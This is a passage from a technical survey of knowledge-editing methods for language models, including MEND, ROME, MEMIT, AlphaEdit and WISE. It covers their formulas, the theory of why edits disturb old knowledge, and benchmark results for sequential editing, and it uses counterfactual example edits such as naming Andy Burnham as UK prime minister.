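Hu and colleagues designed LoRA for tasks, such as turning questions into database queries, where the change should always apply. They hypothesized that adapting a model to a task requires only a low-rank change to its weights, meaning a change in only a few directions, and their results were consistent with this. A thousand unrelated facts have less in common than a thousand examples of one task, so such a small rank may not be enough for them.

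### MEND

Fine-tuning and LoRA require new training for every edit. MEND, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced, trains a second network in advance to make edits. This network converts the gradient that fine-tuning would use into a change to the model's weights that should also work when a question is reworded and leave other answers alone.

The obstacle is size. A matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns has a gradient of 100 million numbers, and even a very simple editor that read them all would need about two trillion weights of its own. MEND avoids this because the gradient has a simple structure. For one token, the matrix computes $z = Wu$, so that

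$$z_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,u_j$$

Let $\delta_i$ be the rate at which the loss changes with $z_i$. A tiny increase in the single weight $W_{ij}$ affects only $z_i$, and it affects it in proportion to $u_j$. The loss therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i\,u_j, \qquad \text{or for the whole matrix} \qquad \nabla_W \ell = \delta u^\top$$

For example, if $u = (1, 2)$ and $\delta = (3, -1)$, the gradient is

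$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 6 \\ -1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both rows are multiples of $u$, which means the matrix has rank one. In LoRA's terms, it is a single pattern-response pair, with $u$ as the pattern. For the large matrix, the 20,000 numbers in $u$ and $\delta$ determine all 100 million entries of the gradient. For a text of several tokens, the full gradient is the sum of one such product per token.

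The editor network takes $u$ and $\delta$ for each token and returns adjusted versions, $\tilde u$ and $\tilde\delta$. The edited matrix is

$$\tilde W = W - \alpha \sum_t \tilde\delta_t\,\tilde u_t^\top$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size that MEND also learns. By adjusting $\tilde u$, the editor can alter which inputs trigger the change, and by adjusting $\tilde\delta$, what the change does. It might, for instance, weaken the parts of $u$ that all questions share and keep those specific to the British prime minister. Mitchell and colleagues initialise the editor so that it returns its inputs unaltered, which means that training starts from the ordinary gradient and improves on it. Matrices of the same shape share one editor, apart from small adjustments for each layer.

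Each training step takes a sample edit, applies it, and tests the edited model on a reworded question $x'$ with answer $y'$ and on a random other question $x_{\text{loc}}$. The loss for the editor is

$$L = -0.1 \log p_{\tilde W}(y' \mid x') + \text{KL}\big(p_W(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}}) \,\big\|\, p_{\tilde W}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}})\big)$$

The first term is small when the edited model answers the rewording correctly. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the edited model's probabilities for the other question have moved from the original model's, and MEND uses it to guard against forgetting. Training adjusts only the editor, not the base model, and takes less than a day on one graphics processor even for models with more than 10 billion parameters. The trained editor then makes each edit in a single step.

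Mitchell and colleagues compared MEND with fine-tuning on four models. For the two GPT models, an edit was a new ten-token continuation of a Wikipedia passage, and the "rewording" was the same passage with its beginning cut off. For the two T5 models, an edit was an answer to a factual question. The first number in each cell is edit success, measured on edited and reworded inputs together. For the GPT models, the second number is the increase in perplexity, where perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text. The T5 models' accuracy on other questions barely changed under any method.

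| Base model | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with a KL penalty | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) | 0.55 / 0.195 | 0.40 / 0.026 | 0.81 / 0.057 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 0.80 / 0.125 | 0.36 / 0.109 | 0.88 / 0.031 |
| T5-XL (2.8 billion) | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| T5-XXL (11 billion) | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

MEND had the highest success on all four models, although it beat plain fine-tuning by only two points on the largest. The KL penalty is the same locality term that MEND uses in training. Adding it to fine-tuning reduced the damage but also prevented many edits from working.

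In one of their examples, a small T5 model that had named Theresa May as British prime minister was edited to name Boris Johnson. It gave the same new answer to "Who is the UK PM?" and still named Narendra Modi as India's leader. Other edits changed answers that should have stayed the same. After an edit about the president of Mexico, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, the model also named him as vice president. A larger T5 model, edited to name Opel as the maker of the Astra, then named Opel as the maker of the Volkswagen Golf and the Ford F-150 too. Mitchell and colleagues attribute these errors to the random choice of $x_{\text{loc}}$. Randomly chosen questions are seldom close to the edit, so the editor gets little training on similar questions whose answers should not change.

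To make several edits at once, MEND computes each separately and adds them up. On the 139-million-parameter BART-base, edit success fell from 98% for one edit to 89% for 25 and 67% for 125, even though Mitchell and colleagues trained the editor for each batch size. Accuracy on other questions fell by only 1.2 points at 125 edits, so the edits seem to have harmed each other more than the rest of the model. At a larger scale, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, used MEND to insert 10,000 facts into GPT-J. The model's accuracy on the edited questions fell from 26.4% before the edits to 19.4% afterwards.

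Sequential editing adds another difficulty because the editor learned to modify the original model, and each edit moves the weights further from it. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) warns that MEND will gradually lose its ability to edit as a result. On Llama 2, Wang and colleagues measured MEND's reliability at 95% after one edit, 26% after ten and zero after 100. According to the survey, a successor called MALMEN can edit thousands of facts at once, but this is batch editing, not sequential editing.

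### ROME and MEMIT

ROME and MEMIT are locate-then-edit methods. They look for where the model recalls a fact, then calculate the change to its parameters with a formula, so they don't need an editor network.

Meng, Bau and colleagues developed causal tracing to find which parts of a model matter most when it recalls a fact. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They added random noise to the numbers representing "Space Needle" so that the model no longer gave this answer, then restored its internal states one at a time to see which brought "Seattle" back. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. At the last token of the subject's name, restoring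 feed-forward outputs in the middle layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

They concluded that feed-forward matrices in the middle layers work roughly like a lookup table. The input to such a matrix is a key $k$ that represents the subject, and the output $Wk$ is a value that represents what the model recalls about it. ROME changes the value for one key, in three steps:

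1. It computes the key $k_*$ for the subject, here "United Kingdom", by averaging the matrix's input over 50 short random texts that end with that name.
2. It searches for a value $v_*$ that would make the model answer "Andy Burnham" if the matrix produced it at that point. A penalty discourages values that also change how the model completes "United Kingdom is a".
3. It changes the matrix so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$.

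The third step uses the formula

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

where $C$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over keys from a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by

$$(v_* - Wk_*) \times \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

The fraction equals 1 for the edited subject and is near zero for subjects with very different keys. The factor $C^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions that ordinary text uses heavily, so the match depends on what is distinctive about the subject. ROME guards against forgetting by choosing, among all matrices that map $k_*$ to $v_*$, the one that least changes the outputs for the sampled keys.

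ROME did well on both reworded prompts and similar subjects, whereas fine-tuning had failed on one or the other. It succeeded on 100% of edited prompts and 96.4% of reworded ones, and 75.4% of similar subjects kept their answers. Fifteen volunteers also rated its generated text as more consistent with the inserted fact, but somewhat less fluent, than text from limited fine-tuning.

Those locality tests, however, keep the relation and change the subject. For the Burnham edit, they would include a question about who leads France, but not one about who led the United Kingdom in 2020. The 2020 question contains the edited subject, so it probably produces nearly the same key and therefore the new value. Whether the model still answers "Boris Johnson" then depends on how later layers use that value. A question that doesn't name the subject, such as "Who leads the British government?", may produce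 a different key and fail to retrieve the new value. ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Meng, Bau and colleagues note that linking Seattle to the Space Needle and the Space Needle to Seattle takes two edits, so "Which office does Andy Burnham hold?" would need a separate edit.

ROME handles one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues introduced, writes many at once. It puts the keys of all the new facts side by side in a matrix $K_1$ and the desired values in $V_1$. With $R = V_1 - WK_1$ for the gap between what the layer should produce and what it does produce, the change is

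$$\Delta = R K_1^\top \big(\lambda C + K_1 K_1^\top\big)^{-1}$$

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT have the same objective, except that the new fact must be stored exactly in ROME, while MEMIT allows a small error. In MEMIT, a larger weight $\lambda$ protects old associations better but makes the new ones less accurate.

MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers, because small changes should do less harm than one large change. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8. It first computes what the hidden state should be after layer 8, then edits the layers in order. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. Each edit alters the input to the next layer, so MEMIT recalculates the keys before editing each one.

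After MEMIT edited 10,000 real facts into GPT-J in one batch, the model answered 96.7% of the edited questions and 89.7% of the rewordings correctly. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 26.6%. Putting many facts into weights can therefore work, although MEND scored 19.4% on the same edited questions. A batch is easier than a sequence because MEMIT can take all the new facts into account together. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that when edits arrive one at a time, both ROME and MEMIT increasingly disturb other facts in GPT-J.

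### AlphaEdit

MEMIT trades off preserving old facts against storing new ones. AlphaEdit tries to avoid this tradeoff by making the weight change depend only on directions in which the keys for old facts have no component. For example, if every key had three numbers and the third was always zero for the facts worth preserving, a change that depended only on the third number would leave those facts unchanged.

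Real keys have thousands of numbers, and the unused directions don't line up with individual positions. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, find them from the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts, which they collect in a matrix $K_0$. The eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$ are directions, and each eigenvalue shows how heavily the keys use that direction. Fang and colleagues keep the directions with eigenvalues below 0.01 and build from them a projection matrix $P$, which erases everything else. Replacing $\Delta$ with $\Delta P$ then gives

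$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 \approx WK_0$$

AlphaEdit chooses the $\Delta$ that minimises

$$\lVert (W + \Delta P)K_1 - V_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P K_p \rVert^2$$

The first term is small when the new facts produce the right values, and the second is small when the overall change is small. The matrix $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits, so the third term penalizes changes that would undo them. Earlier edits get weaker protection than the original knowledge because the method weighs them against the new facts instead of projecting the change away from them. The projection requires only one extra line of code in MEMIT, and a developer can compute $P$ once and reuse it for every edit.

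Fang and colleagues prove that the projection leaves preserved knowledge unchanged if there are directions that old facts don't use at all. In practice eigenvalues are rarely zero, which is why they need the cut-off, and the guarantee covers only facts whose keys resemble those in the sample. AlphaEdit also can't use the part of a new key that lies in the protected directions. Because Wikipedia contains a lot of text about the United Kingdom, AlphaEdit may be able to use less of the key for the Burnham edit than for an edit about an obscure village.

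The measured protection is considerable but incomplete. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 counterfactual edits to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, in batches of 100, and judged success by the same lenient test as for ROME.

| Llama 3 | Edited prompts | Reworded prompts | Similar subjects that keep their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
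| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

If the guarantee had held for these similar subjects, the last column would have stayed near 89.5%. The edits affected the model's general abilities less, and its scores on six language tasks were still at about their original level after 3,000 edits. On GPT-J, MEMIT already succeeded on 98.6% of edited prompts, so the large gap in the table is partly specific to Llama 3.

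### WISE

WISE applies its change only to some questions, whereas all the methods described so far apply theirs to every question and try to make it harmless where it isn't wanted. WISE copies one feed-forward matrix from a fairly late layer, such as layer 27 in Llama 2, and fine-tunes the copy on the edits. Wang and colleagues call the original matrix $W$ the main memory and the copy $W'$ the side memory.

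For each question, WISE calculates an activation score, which is the size of the difference between the two matrices' outputs:

$$s(u) = \lVert (W' - W)u \rVert$$

Since $W' - W$ is the change $\Delta$, the score measures how much the edits would alter the layer's output for this input. The layer then uses

$$\begin{cases} W'u & \text{if } s(u) > \epsilon \\ Wu & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\epsilon$ is the lowest score of any edited question so far. One edit with an unusually low score lowers the threshold for all questions, so more unrelated questions may pass it.

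Ordinary fine-tuning wouldn't reliably produce high scores for edited questions and low ones for the rest, so WISE adds a term to the loss. With $u_e$ for the input from an edited question and $u_i$ for the input from an irrelevant one, the term is

$$\max(0,\, s(u_i) - a) + \max(0,\, b - s(u_e)) + \max\big(0,\, g - (s(u_e) - s(u_i))\big)$$

The routing term is zero once irrelevant questions score below $a$, edited questions score above $b$, and the two scores differ by at least $g$. This routing is WISE's main safeguard against forgetting. When Wang and colleagues removed the term, locality after 1,000 edits fell from 1.00 to 0.72.

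Routing protects the original knowledge, but edits can still overwrite one another inside the side memory. WISE therefore divides the edits into groups and gives each group its own copy of the side memory and its own random mask. Training on a group adjusts only the fraction of weights that its mask selects. With two groups and masks that each select 20% of the weights, each group can adjust about 9 million of the 45 million weights in the Llama 2 matrix, and both masks include about 1.8 million of the same weights.

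WISE then merges the copies into one side memory with Ties-Merge, which takes each copy's difference from the original matrix and drops the smallest changes. Where the copies changed a weight in opposite directions, it picks the dominant direction and averages only the changes in that direction. WISE worked best when the masks shared around 3% of the weights rather than none. Wang and colleagues suspect that the shared weights act as anchors that help the copies merge. The merged side memory adds 0.64% to the model's size. When it fills up, WISE can start another and use whichever has the highest activation score for the question.

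WISE stores facts in weights, but like SERAC it decides whether a query falls within an edit's scope, so it has features of both families. It can therefore make the same mistakes as SERAC, such as activating the side memory for a question about 2020 or failing to activate it for a question about the prime minister's university.

After a match, WISE replaces only one matrix. Unlike SERAC, it leaves the rest of the base model in place, including the knowledge that Burnham went to Cambridge. The model may still have trouble retrieving that knowledge. Llama 2 has 32 layers, so if "Burnham" first emerges at layer 27, only a few layers remain to look up his university, unless the model writes his name first and continues from there.

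A developer can restore the original model exactly by discarding the whole side memory. But training and merging have blended the Burnham edit with the others, so the developer can't delete just that edit, which SERAC would allow.

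## Theory: why changing weights disturbs old knowledge

A simplified layer shows how an edit to one fact can disturb another. Suppose the layer stores facts as ROME assumes, so that a key $k$ represents what the question is about and the matrix returns the value $Wk$. Let every key have length 1. To make the key $k_e$ return a new value $v_*$, an editor adds the rank-one matrix $d\,k_e^\top$, where $d = v_* - Wk_e$ is the gap between the new value and the old one. The output for any other key $k$ then changes by

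$$d\,(k_e \cdot k)$$

The overlap $k_e \cdot k$ is 1 if the keys are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. An edit therefore leaves another fact unchanged only if the two keys are perpendicular. With an overlap of 0.1, the other fact's value shifts by a tenth of $d$.

One such shift is probably harmless, but shifts add up. Suppose 100 edits each have a $d$ of length 1 and each overlaps with the same old fact by either 0.1 or −0.1. If the signs are independent, the shifts partly cancel, and the typical total grows with the square root of the number of edits:

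$$0.1 \times \sqrt{100} = 1$$

The old fact has now shifted as much as an edit shifts its target fact. If all the shifts pointed the same way, they would total 10.

Larger layers can take more edits before the shift reaches a given size. Keys that point in random directions in $m$ dimensions typically overlap by $1/\sqrt{m}$, so an overlap of 0.1 corresponds to 100 dimensions. The squared shift after $N$ edits is then about $N/m$, the same ratio that *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) derives for the noise in a linear memory. With 11,008 dimensions, as in the Llama 2 matrix that WISE copies, a shift of 1 would take about 11,000 edits if the keys pointed in random directions, but in a real model they don't.

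### How much real keys overlap

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived the corresponding sum for repeated ROME edits. After $n$ edits, the value of old fact $j$ has shifted by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{ij}\,\delta_i, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{k_i^\top C^{-1} k_j}{k_i^\top C^{-1} k_i}$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change that edit $i$ makes to its own value, and $p_{ij}$ is the fraction from ROME's formula, which replaces the simple overlap. Each later edit disturbs the earlier ones in the same way, so the first edits in a sequence are disturbed most.

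The interference disappears only if every $p_{ij}$ is zero. A space with $m$ dimensions can have at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, so a layer that stores more than $m$ facts has to use directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which researchers call superposition. Hu, Cao and colleagues computed $p_{ij}$ for all pairs of 128 subjects in models with up to 13 billion parameters. Most values were near zero, but every layer of every model had some that weren't. Within a model family, the values were closer to zero in larger models, which suggests that an edit to a larger model disturbs other facts less.

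A few pairs overlapped almost completely. In the first layer of GPT-J, the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky had a value of 1.00, so an edit there that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would do the same to Bukovsky's. Hu, Cao and colleagues think this happens because the two facts are closely related. Another possible reason is that the names end in the same letters, since the first layer has barely begun to combine the parts of a name. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1", which end in the same digit, also had a value of 1.00. Editing methods such as MEMIT change later layers, where similar spelling probably matters less.

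In the small artificial model used in *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), facts with the same answer had similar keys, while an unrelated fact had a clearly different key. Interference should therefore be worst among related facts.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested this by fine-tuning models on facts about invented entities. When the names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena" for a city, the models began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan, and this forgetting grew sharply with the number of new facts. When the names were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb42", the models forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. If limited capacity had caused the forgetting, a million new facts should have caused it whatever the names were.

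Theory also makes a lack of capacity an unlikely explanation. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) proves that a feed-forward block with $P$ parameters can store a number of facts proportional to $P/\log P$, far more than the linear layer above. The block's capacity falls when the keys cluster together.

### Directions in which hidden states barely vary

Ren and colleagues offer another explanation, which concerns the layer's outputs instead of its keys. They ran $n = 100{,}000$ text samples through a model and recorded the hidden state, the list of numbers that a feed-forward layer produces. A singular value decomposition of these states gives a set of perpendicular directions $u_k$, each with a singular value $\sigma_k$. Along $u_k$, the states typically vary by $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$. If an edit moves the hidden state by $\Delta h$, the movement along $u_k$ is $c_k = u_k \cdot \Delta h$, and its size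 relative to the normal variation is

$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

When $R_k$ is above 1, the edit has moved the state further in that direction than it normally varies.

In layer 5 of Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, the largest singular value is 194.1 and the smallest is 0.00000338. Suppose an edit moves the hidden state by 0.001 in each of these two directions. Since $\sqrt{100{,}000} \approx 316$,

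$$R_{\text{largest}} = \frac{316 \times 0.001}{194.1} \approx 0.0016, \qquad R_{\text{smallest}} = \frac{316 \times 0.001}{0.00000338} \approx 94{,}000$$

A movement that is negligible in one direction is enormous in the other. Ren and colleagues argue that such distortions spread through later layers, making the model forget unrelated facts and reason badly.

Ren and colleagues assume that hidden states vary very little in some directions, which they call dimensional collapse, that a single edit is small enough for a linear approximation to hold, and that the directions $u_k$ stay roughly the same over a short run of edits. Under these assumptions, the worst case is that every edit adds the same movement along a weak direction, so $R_k$ grows in proportion to the number of edits. If the movements had independent signs, 100 edits would multiply the typical distortion by 10 instead of 100.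 But the weak directions themselves shift as edits accumulate, which Ren and colleagues think makes the real damage worse than their formula predicts.

To link distortion to behaviour, they compared the median $R_k$ with performance at several points in a sequence of edits. The table gives rank correlations, where −1 means performance always fell as $R_k$ rose.

| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Portability |
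|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | −0.86 | −0.86 | −0.91 | −0.86 |
| MEMIT | −0.96 | −0.42 | −0.73 | −0.81 |
| WISE | −0.77 | −0.08 | −0.49 | −0.66 |
| AlphaEdit | −0.20 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

The correlations for ROME are strong, but anything that grows with the number of edits would correlate with declining performance, even if it did not cause the decline. None of AlphaEdit's correlations is statistically significant. Ren and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's projection, which confines changes to directions that old facts hardly use, may explain the difference.

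### Does a large relative change do harm?

The effect of an edit on the model's answer depends on how far the hidden state moves and how sensitive later layers are to that movement. For small changes, the effect of moving by $c_k$ along $u_k$ is roughly $c_k$ times the sensitivity to $u_k$, regardless of the normal variation $\sigma_k$. A movement can therefore be huge compared with $\sigma_k$ and still have no noticeable effect. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) makes this point about the final hidden state, where even a large change barely affects the output if it lies in directions that the last matrix maps close to zero.

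Weak directions can still matter. In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) found that two directions account for 90% of the variance in the final layer of GPT-2 small but contribute almost nothing to its predictions, which depend on hundreds of weaker directions. When he moved the hidden state equally far in different directions, the predictions changed by an average KL divergence of 0.12 for the eight highest-variance directions, 0.56 for random ones and 6.0 for the eight that his method had identified as most influential. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that GPT-2's sensitivity is roughly equal in all 768 directions when averaged over tokens. If the same is true of Llama, the two movements of 0.001 in the example above do about equal harm, although their $R_k$ values differ by a factor of 57 million.

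Ren and colleagues' own measurements also raise doubts about $R_k$. In layer 5 of Llama 3.1, a single edit by AlphaEdit, MEMIT or ROME gave 4,095 of 4,096 directions an $R_k$ above 1. The figures were almost the same in a reasoning model based on Llama, yet AlphaEdit barely affected that model's mathematics scores even after 100 edits. MEND gave at most 14 directions per layer of Llama 3.1 an $R_k$ above 1, but it is among the first methods to fail under sequential editing.

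MEMIT's average $R_k$ in layer 5 was 339, but about 99% of that average came from a single direction with an $R_k$ of 1.38 million. That direction's singular value may be partly a rounding error, because it is about 57 million times smaller than the largest one, and single-precision arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits. Measurements of the weaker directions also fluctuated. On a scale where 1 means no change, the alignment of the top 2,000 directions with the originals was 0.003 after one AlphaEdit edit, 0.940 after two and 0.002 after four, a reversal that steadily accumulating damage wouldn't produce.

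In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute the damage to changes in the strongest directions instead. They decomposed the weight matrices of Llama 3 rather than its hidden states. Random changes to the strongest directions sharply reduced the model's general abilities, while changes of the same size to the weakest had little effect. During 2,000 MEMIT edits, the strongest directions gradually rotated, and performance collapsed in the second half of the sequence. Their remedy, REVIVE, removes the part of each edit that touches the strongest directions. With it, MEMIT still succeeded on 83.45% of edits to Llama 3 after 10,000 edits. A matrix usually produces little variation along its weakest output directions. Ren and colleagues consider such low-variation directions fragile, yet the model does better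 when REVIVE steers edits towards them.

Ren and colleagues write that a large $R_k$ doesn't directly imply a failure in behaviour, and they call their theory "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a conclusive theory". The evidence for interference between overlapping keys is stronger, because Kaplan and colleagues varied the overlap and saw forgetting change with it.

### What predicts forgetting in fine-tuning

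The overlap argument also applies to ordinary fine-tuning. If $g_{\text{new}}$ and $g_{\text{old}}$ are the gradients for a new and an old fact, a training step of size $\eta$ on the new fact changes the loss on the old one by about $-\eta\, g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$. For a single token, each gradient has the form $\delta u^\top$ that MEND relies on, which gives

$$g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}} = (\delta_{\text{old}} \cdot \delta_{\text{new}})\,(u_{\text{old}} \cdot u_{\text{new}})$$

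Training on the new fact therefore harms the old one when their inputs overlap and learning them requires moving the output in opposite directions. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) reports that when models learned new facts, forgetting was concentrated among old facts whose gradients strongly opposed those of the new ones.

Nobody can compute gradients for everything a model knows, so researchers have looked for a simpler way to predict forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposed using the KL divergence to measure how far the model's outputs on the new task drift from the original model's. In a small image classifier, this drift explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight change explained 34% to 58%. In language models with 3 billion parameters, drift explained 71%. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than fine-tuning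 on supplied answers. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to its smaller drift, since it reinforces answers that the model already sometimes gives. For the same reason, it is little help with a new fact, because a model that always answers "Keir Starmer" never produces "Andy Burnham" for the training to reinforce.

Later studies found a weaker link between drift and forgetting. Across the models and methods in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), the correlation was 0.52, so drift explained only about 27% of the variation in forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) suggests that damage to the model's internal circuits may account for some of the rest. According to *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), drift on the new task indicates forgetting only when the old and new tasks are similar enough.

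Similarity may also explain why two attempts to limit drift had different results. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a mixture of known and new facts, then tested it on other facts it had known. Accuracy fell by about 15 points from its peak. When they penalised drift from an earlier copy of the model, accuracy fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned almost as many new facts. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, trained models on documents containing new knowledge and tested skills such as mathematics and following instructions. On a 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning lowered mathematics scores by over 25 points, and adding a penalty on drift generally made little difference. Kaplan and colleagues' training data included facts of the kind they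 tested, so limiting drift on those data also protected the test facts. The documents in the second study probably exercised few of the skills needed for mathematics.

### Why LoRA forgets less and learns less

LoRA often causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but the difference depends on the task and the rank. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), models trained on programming instructions scored 0.414 on tests of earlier abilities after full fine-tuning and 0.509 after LoRA with rank 64. For models trained on mathematics instructions, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.559 after full fine-tuning and 0.567 after LoRA with rank 256.

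*A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) analyses a simplified network that learns two tasks in turn. Freezing the original weights reduces interference because the features learned for the first task stay in place. Learning is slower because the low-rank addition starts at zero and contributes little until training gives it useful directions. In this model, low rank alone doesn't prevent forgetting. Forgetting also depends on how the directions LoRA changes relate to the features already learned. When those features are highly specialised for the first task, LoRA forgets as much as full fine-tuning. Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, similarly concludes that rank matters mainly when the old and new tasks would change the weights in similar directions.

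LoRA did little to prevent forgetting in the fact-learning experiments of Kaplan and colleagues. They tried several LoRA ranks and other ways of restricting weight changes, and accuracy on the old facts ended between 78% and 84%, compared with 78% for standard fine-tuning and 91% with the penalty on drift. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that LoRA often reduced forgetting, but the models also learned less from the new documents. Similarly, *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that penalising changes to LoRA's weights more heavily reduces forgetting but makes learning slower or less complete.

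### From a stored fact to a usable one

Overlap between keys is sometimes useful. The question "Who leads the British government?" can retrieve the new value only if its key overlaps with the key of the edited question, so an editor that removed all overlap would also prevent generalisation.

But overlap doesn't connect the new fact to its consequences. Suppose the question "Which university did the prime minister attend?" has a key that overlaps with the edited one by 0.5. The layer adds half of $d$ to its output, which moves it from Starmer towards Burnham, but nothing in $d$ points towards Cambridge, Burnham's university. To answer "Cambridge", the model has to use "Burnham" as the key for a second lookup, and theories of interference don't predict whether it will. An edit could disturb hundreds of other facts and still leave the model giving the old answer, "Leeds".

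## Tests with long sequences of single-fact edits

In most experiments on sequential editing, researchers edit a list of new answers into a model one at a time, then test the final model's reliability, generalisation and locality. The list usually comes from CounterFact or from zsRE, a collection of short factual questions originally built to test reading comprehension. One zsRE edit makes Dagobert the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth.

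Repeating the test after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 edits shows how well a method holds up as edits accumulate. If almost every edit succeeds when made alone, but only three quarters succeed in a sequence of a thousand, the edits have probably interfered with one another. These tests are less informative about everyday updating because many of the new facts are false, few are related, and most are edited only once, whereas a real fact such as the name of the British prime minister can change repeatedly.

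### WISE and the "impossible triangle"

Wang and colleagues compared WISE with other methods on zsRE. The table gives some of their results, in percent, for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Elastic weight consolidation is fine-tuning with a penalty for changing weights that mattered for earlier material. DEFER is a method inspired by SERAC.

| Method | Reliability, 1 edit | Reliability, 1,000 edits | Generalisation, 1,000 edits | Locality, 1,000 edits |
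|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation | 96 | 76 | 69 | 8 |
| MEND | 95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ROME | 85 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| MEMIT, in batches | 84 | 69 | 65 | 62 |
| DEFER | 68 | 3 | 3 | 74 |
| GRACE | 99 | 93 | 8 | 100 |
| WISE | 98 | 77 | 72 | 100 |

According to Wang and colleagues, no method before WISE achieved high reliability, generalisation and locality together over a long sequence of edits. They call this the "impossible triangle". Changing the model's weights damages unrelated knowledge and earlier edits. Retrieving stored activations avoids that damage, but the model then fails on reworded prompts. They present WISE's side memory and routing as the solution.

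The claim about retrieval rests on GRACE and DEFER. Neither puts the new fact in the prompt for the base model to read, so the triangle is not evidence against RAG. The claim about editing weights fits the results for MEND and ROME well, but MEMIT did moderately well on all three measures when edits were made in batches.

WISE also performed worse as the number of edits grew. After 3,000 edits, its locality was still 100%, but its average over the three measures had fallen to 71%, so reliability and generalisation averaged about 57%. A version with several side memories averaged 73%. When Wang and colleagues always selected the right side memory, the average rose to 82%, so much of the loss came from using the wrong one.

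An average score over all the edits doesn't show which ones a method loses. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Decoupling via Orthogonal Projection for Lifelong Editing of Large Language Models*, tested the first 50 WISE edits right after making them and again after 3,000 edits. Reliability on those 50 had fallen by an average of 36% and generalisation by 33%. WISE is much better at preserving the original model than at preserving early edits as later ones are added.

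Two edits about Smith Mountain Dam in Virginia illustrate the problem. The first gives the body of water beside the dam as Swan River, and the next gives it as Smith River. When asked the first question again, the edited model answered "Smithan River". The example is odd because both questions ask for the same fact, so the second answer should arguably have replaced the first, but a blend of the two names is wrong either way.

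### Ren and colleagues' comparison

Ren and colleagues tested these methods more strictly by having the edited model write its answer without help. They used three general models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, a reasoning model of the same size (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B) and two models with 13 and 14 billion. They compared GRACE and Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR) with nine methods that change or add weights. SCR is a simple form of RAG that stores the new facts as text, retrieves the closest ones, filters them and puts the remaining facts in the prompt.

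A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer. Its judgments matched human judgments in 96% of 250 sampled cases. The table gives the percentage scores for Llama 3.1 after the full zsRE list of roughly 1,300 edits.

| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 2.7 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 3.7 |
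| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 2.8 | 2.5 | 10.3 | 2.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
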